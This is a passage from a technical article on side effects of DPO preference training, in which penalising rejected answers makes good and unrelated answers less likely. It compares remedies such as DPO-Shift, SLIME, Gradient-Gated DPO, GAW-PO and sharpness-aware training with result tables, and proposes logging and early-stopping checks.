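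The band also concerns only the two answers in the pair. A run could stay inside it throughout while other reasonable answers lost probability.

### Holding up the chosen answer

The oldest remedy adds a supervised term to the loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log p_w$$

This term adds a constant $\lambda$ to $d_w$, so training keeps raising the probability of the chosen answer even after the margin has grown large. In the refusal experiment described earlier, adding such a term stopped DPO from making the models refuse less.

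A supervised term that is too strong can raise the probability of the rejected answer as well. Chen and colleagues often saw this with CPO, a method that combines a margin loss with a supervised term. The supervised term also trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, which can harm the model if those answers are only the better of two weak ones, as in the experiments on weak Qwen answers.

DPO-Positive (DPOP), a 2024 variant of DPO, subtracts a penalty of $\lambda\max(0,\log(q_w/p_w))$ from the margin. The penalty is zero unless the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model, so it opposes a fall below that level without continually pushing the probability up.

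Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the other push instead. They multiply the rejected answer's part of the margin by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_w}{q_w}-f\,\beta\log\frac{p_l}{q_l}\right)$$

The ratio of the weights becomes $1/f$. In the example above, $f$ would have to be between about 0.53 and 0.83 to reach the band. A factor of 0.95 would slow the chosen answer's fall but not stop it.

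Yang and colleagues prove that, compared with one step of DPO, one step of DPO-Shift adds $(1-f)u_1$ to the chosen answer's log-probability and $(1-f)u_2$ to a smoothed measure of how often the model ranks the pair correctly. The quantity $u_1$ depends on the inner product of the chosen and rejected answers' gradients, and $u_2$ depends on that inner product minus the squared length of the rejected answer's gradient. For Llama 3-8B on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, $u_1$ was positive for 71% of pairs and $u_2$ was negative for 82%. A smaller $f$ therefore usually keeps the chosen answer more likely but teaches the preference less well.

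The table shows scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark with a model as judge.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO ($f=1$) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.8$ | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |

Halving the penalty clearly hurt performance, while milder reductions made little consistent difference. The effect on probabilities was much larger. With $f$ at 0.95, the Llama model gave the tokens of held-out chosen answers a typical probability of about 0.22, compared with 0.05 after DPO. DPO had made those answers far less likely with almost no effect on the benchmark score, so some of the displacement was probably harmless.

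Strengthening the penalty even slightly was disastrous. With $f$ at 1.05, the Llama model soon wrote unreadable text.

### Easing off once the rejected answer is rare

Since squeezing is worst when training keeps penalising an answer that has become improbable, a loss can weaken the penalty at that point. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, do this with a soft floor under the probability of each token in the rejected answer. For a token with probability $\pi_t$, they add to the loss a term proportional to

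$$\big[\operatorname{softplus}(-\log\pi_t-\delta)\big]^{2.5},\qquad \operatorname{softplus}(u)=\log(1+e^u)$$

With $\delta$ at 1.25, this expression is about 0.04 for a token with a probability of 0.9, 0.4 for a probability of 0.29, and 21 for a probability of 0.01. SLIME also includes a supervised term for the chosen answer, and it stops pushing the two answers apart once the gap between their average log-probabilities per token reaches 1.5.

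According to the paper's gradient formulas and default settings, the floor outweighs the push against the rejected answer for any token with a probability below about 1.5%, whether the token is part of a sound sentence or is the mistake itself. If a model had a 1% chance of writing a wrong dose, training on a rejected answer that contained the wrong dose could directly make that token more likely.

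SLIME scored 0.6 to 1.0 points higher than DPO on MT-Bench with all three models tested, which had 3 to 4 billion parameters. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it scored slightly higher with two models and lower with the third. Afanasyev and Iov also tested SLIME on Gemma3-4B with parts of the method removed. Removing the supervised term lowered the MT-Bench score the most, from 6.15 to 5.21, while removing the floor lowered it to 5.74. But keeping the floor and changing its exponent from 2.5 gave scores of 5.66 to 5.86, about the same as having no floor. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the supervised term than for the floor. SLIME needs no reference model, but it has seven settings to tune.

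Gradient-Gated DPO, the method with which Mouiche and Bahi reduced the damage to unrelated answers, multiplies the rejected answer's part of the margin by a gate:

$$g=\sigma\big(\alpha(s-\tau)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities, $\tau$ is 0.10 and $\alpha$ is 50. The gate is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.2, 0.5 when $s$ is 0.1, and 0.08 when $s$ is 0.05. The method resembles DPO-Shift, except that the factor depends on each rejected answer's current token probabilities. A second version replaces the mean with the answer's tenth-percentile token probability, to detect a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise fluent answer.

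The gate also keeps the chosen answer's push strong for longer, because it makes the margin inside the loss grow more slowly.

Training with the gate raised the probability of chosen answers in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The need for the gate varied, however. Plain DPO on HH-RLHF lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, far less than for Pythia-410M. Gated models won 52% to 69% of the comparisons of answer quality, but this evidence is thin because the comparisons used just 30 prompts. The best value of $\tau$ depends on the model and the data.

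### Penalising only some tokens

In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) try to identify the parts of a rejected answer that, if suppressed, would make good answers less likely. Their method weakens the penalty on individual tokens, like NTHR, the method for GRPO described earlier, but it compares gradients directly.

For each rejected token $t$, GAW-PO computes the gradient $g_t$ that would raise its probability. It then measures how well $g_t$ matches two other gradients: that of the chosen answer in the same pair, and the average for all the chosen answers in the dataset. The token's weight is

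$$w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right),\qquad s_t=\max\big(\langle g_t,g_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\langle g_t,g_{\text{all}}\rangle\big)$$

A high $s_t$ means that penalising the token would undo learning from good answers, so the token gets a low weight. In one rejected answer about chemical oxides, the word "acid" got a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong.

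The fraction inside the formula is always between −1 and 1, so every weight is between 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO therefore weakens the penalty on all rejected tokens, including the mistakes. The average weight was 0.489. Dutulescu and colleagues gave every token that average weight in one run and random weights in another, to separate the effect of weakening the penalties overall from the effect of choosing which tokens to penalise less. All these runs used a $\beta$ of 0.002, which lets the model move far from its reference. Plain DPO lost nearly all its performance at this setting.

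| Weights on rejected tokens | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| From gradients | 47.8 |
| The same for every token | 45.7 |
| Random | 44.5 |

Halving every penalty was enough to prevent the collapse. Choosing the tokens added 2.1 points, more than half of which came from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+.

In the paper's main comparison, at the more usual $\beta$ of 0.1, GAW-PO scored 42.0 and DPO scored 41.0. But GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high as DPO's, which could explain some or all of the difference. The tests at different values of $\beta$ are fairer because both methods used the same learning rate. In those tests, GAW-PO's best result beat DPO's best.

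Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, about one and a half times as long as a training run, but a developer can reuse the weights in later runs. The researchers tested one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, reasoning, code and factual questions. It is unknown whether the method works for tone.

### Changing the preparation or the optimiser

Before DPO, Ren and Sutherland added a supervised stage that trains the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers. This changes the model that DPO starts from, but not DPO's loss function. It makes the rejected answers more probable and, because those answers are often reasonably good too, also raises the probability of a wider range of suitable replies.

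The benefit depended on how long DPO ran. The table shows how often their model beat one trained only on the chosen answers before DPO.

| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Training the model on the rejected answers before DPO makes it slightly worse until DPO corrects this. It is also a poor choice when the rejected answers are dangerous, because it teaches the model to give them.

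Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, change the optimiser. Sharpness-aware training first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favours solutions where small changes to the parameters matter less. Luo and colleagues make the temporary move only in the output layer $W$:

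$$W'=W+\rho\,\frac{\nabla_W\mathcal L}{\lVert\nabla_W\mathcal L\rVert}$$

($\rho$ is now the size of the temporary move.) In a simplified model with fixed features, a penalty widens the gap between the model's probabilities and the penalised answer. The gap grows fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply, and the researchers trace squeezing to this growth. In a direction with curvature $\lambda_k$, each ordinary step multiplies the gap by $1+c\lambda_k$, where $c$ depends on the step size. The sharpness-aware step multiplies it by

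$$1+c\,(\lambda_k-r\lambda_k^2)$$

where $r$ grows with $\rho$. If $r$ is 0.2, growth is 10% slower where the curvature is 0.5 but only 2% slower where it is 0.1. The method thus acts most strongly where squeezing is worst.

The method added 2% to 3% to training time. On HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B's answers beat the dataset's chosen answers 60.5% of the time, up from 56.4% with ordinary DPO. When $\rho$ was 0.01, a hundred times the best setting, the move was too large, and the model's win rate against its own starting point fell from 70.5% to 65.5%.

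Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT at a low learning rate. This time ordinary DPO hardly reduced refusals, which went from 72.3% to 70.8% on about 65 held-out prompts, a difference of one prompt. Their method raised the rate to 75.4%. Filtering out half the pairs by CHES score gave 78.5%, and combining the filtering with the new method gave 87.7%. The combination looks promising, but the low learning rate seems to have prevented most of the original damage by itself.

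### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | What changes | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised term | Constant extra push for the chosen answer | Almost none | Imitates weak chosen answers |
| DPOP | Extra push if the chosen answer falls below its starting point | Almost none | Protects only the chosen answer |
| Reward calibration | Balance of the two pushes | 4% to 18% more time | Ignores answers outside the pair |
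| DPO-Shift | Weaker push against every rejected answer | One setting | Teaches the preference less well |
| SLIME | Floor under rejected tokens, plus a supervised term | Seven settings | Can raise rare mistakes |
| Gradient-Gated DPO | Weaker push against rare rejected answers | A threshold to tune | Smaller margin |
| GAW-PO | Weaker push against useful tokens | About 1.5 training runs, once | Untested on tone |
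| Supervised stage on both answers | Starting probabilities | An extra training stage | Teaches bad answers first |
| Sharpness-aware training | How the optimiser computes each step | 2% to 3% more time | Harmful if set too high |

When the chosen answers are good, a modest supervised term is a sensible first choice because it is easy to add and the ablations support it. When the chosen answers are weak, or the rejected ones come from other models and are improbable from the start, a gate addresses the problem more directly. GAW-PO is worth the extra effort mainly when a developer plans many runs on the same data and wants to train far from the reference model. In every case, a lower learning rate is easier to try first.

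### Why no loss can repair a wrong label

A developer could go further than any of these methods by removing the penalty and training only on the plain answer. In the four-option example, this barely helps if the raters were wrong to reject the question about which plant the user has. One update that raises the plain answer's probability, with a step size of 1, lowers the probability of asking from 0.40 to 0.23, compared with 0.22 after one direct penalty on the question. The probabilities add up to one, so training the model to prefer the wrong response lowers the probability of the right one even without a penalty.

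The more selective methods don't help much either. A gate applies the full penalty to answers the model gives often, so a model that often asks the question would be penalised almost fully until it rarely asked. GAW-PO treats the label as correct and gives more weight to rejected tokens that differ from chosen answers. The words of a question probably have little in common with those of a plain answer, so they would get some of the highest weights.

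The objective's comparison with the whole dataset could offer some protection, but this depends on the choice of data. If the dataset contains medical prompts for which the chosen answer asks a question, the average gradient may partly match the gradient for the question about the plant, which would shrink the penalty on that question. If questions appear only in rejected answers, nothing in the average would reduce the penalty.

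### What to log during training

Training programs commonly report the loss and the margin, but both can improve while every answer a developer cares about becomes less likely. A fuller set of Mouiche and Bahi's measurements on Pythia-410M shows how little a developer can learn from the margin. The figures are changes in log-probability from the start of preference training.

| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
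|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| Supervised stage on both, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gradient-Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |

IPO aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO also ties each answer's score to a fixed target. The two largest margins came with the largest losses among unrelated answers. But a smaller margin doesn't guarantee small losses, since the supervised stage on both answers gave about the same margin as the gate and still had large losses. Cal-DPO did almost as well as the gate without checking whether an answer was rare, so limiting the total push may provide much of the benefit.

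DPO-Shift did poorly here, but in its own paper it kept chosen answers much more likely than DPO did. Yang and colleagues trained larger models for one pass over the data, while Mouiche and Bahi trained a small one for five or six. The settings of $f$ may also have differed.

A developer should therefore separately log the average log-probability of chosen answers, of rejected answers, and of reasonable answers to unrelated prompts. The last group should include the behaviour most at risk. For the plant example, it would contain clarifying questions about medicines, files and soil that are not in the training data. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens makes long and short answers comparable. Measuring these averages takes one run of the model over each answer and no extra training. Ren and Sutherland did it every 25 updates.

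If the model's most likely tokens become even more likely while all three averages fall, that is a sign of squeezing. But the averages can fall either because the model has lost the behaviour or because its wording has changed harmlessly, so the developer also needs to sample new answers and count how often the behaviour appears.

### When to stop

The following rule combines both kinds of measurement:

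1. Before training, record the log-probability per token of the reasonable answers to unrelated prompts, and how often the model shows the behaviour when it should.
2. Repeat the log-probability measurement at regular intervals, about 20 times per run, and save the model each time.
3. If the average has fallen by more than 0.1 per token at two checks in a row, sample new answers and test the behaviour. Also run this test at a few fixed points, in case the averages miss a change.
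4. If the behaviour has become less common by more than the limit set in advance, stop and return to the last saved model that passes the behavioural test.

A fall of 0.1 means a typical token has become about 10% less likely. The 0.1 figure is a starting point, and the developer should adjust it after seeing an ordinary run.

Stopping training as soon as the chosen answers become less likely would be too strict. In the refusal experiment, the filtered run made the models refuse more often even though the chosen refusals became less likely. Requiring two bad readings also avoids stopping for a brief dip like the one in OLMo-1B.

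Training may cause more trouble later in a run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, measured how the two halves of DPO's gradient related to the finished model's answers. The half that penalises rejected answers had a weak influence at first and gradually became dominant. But they also found that parts of training that seem to work against the final answers can act as useful regularisation, so stopping as soon as the penalties dominate could lose a benefit.

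No study seems to have tested this stopping rule. Ren and Sutherland warn against running DPO for too long, but they compared fixed numbers of passes. Afanasyev and Iov evaluated their models every 1,000 steps and never stopped early. A fair test would compare the rule with a gate and with a lower learning rate, all at the same final margin, and count how often each model still asked the questions it should. If the rule stops a run almost at once, the developer should recheck the labels before trying another loss.
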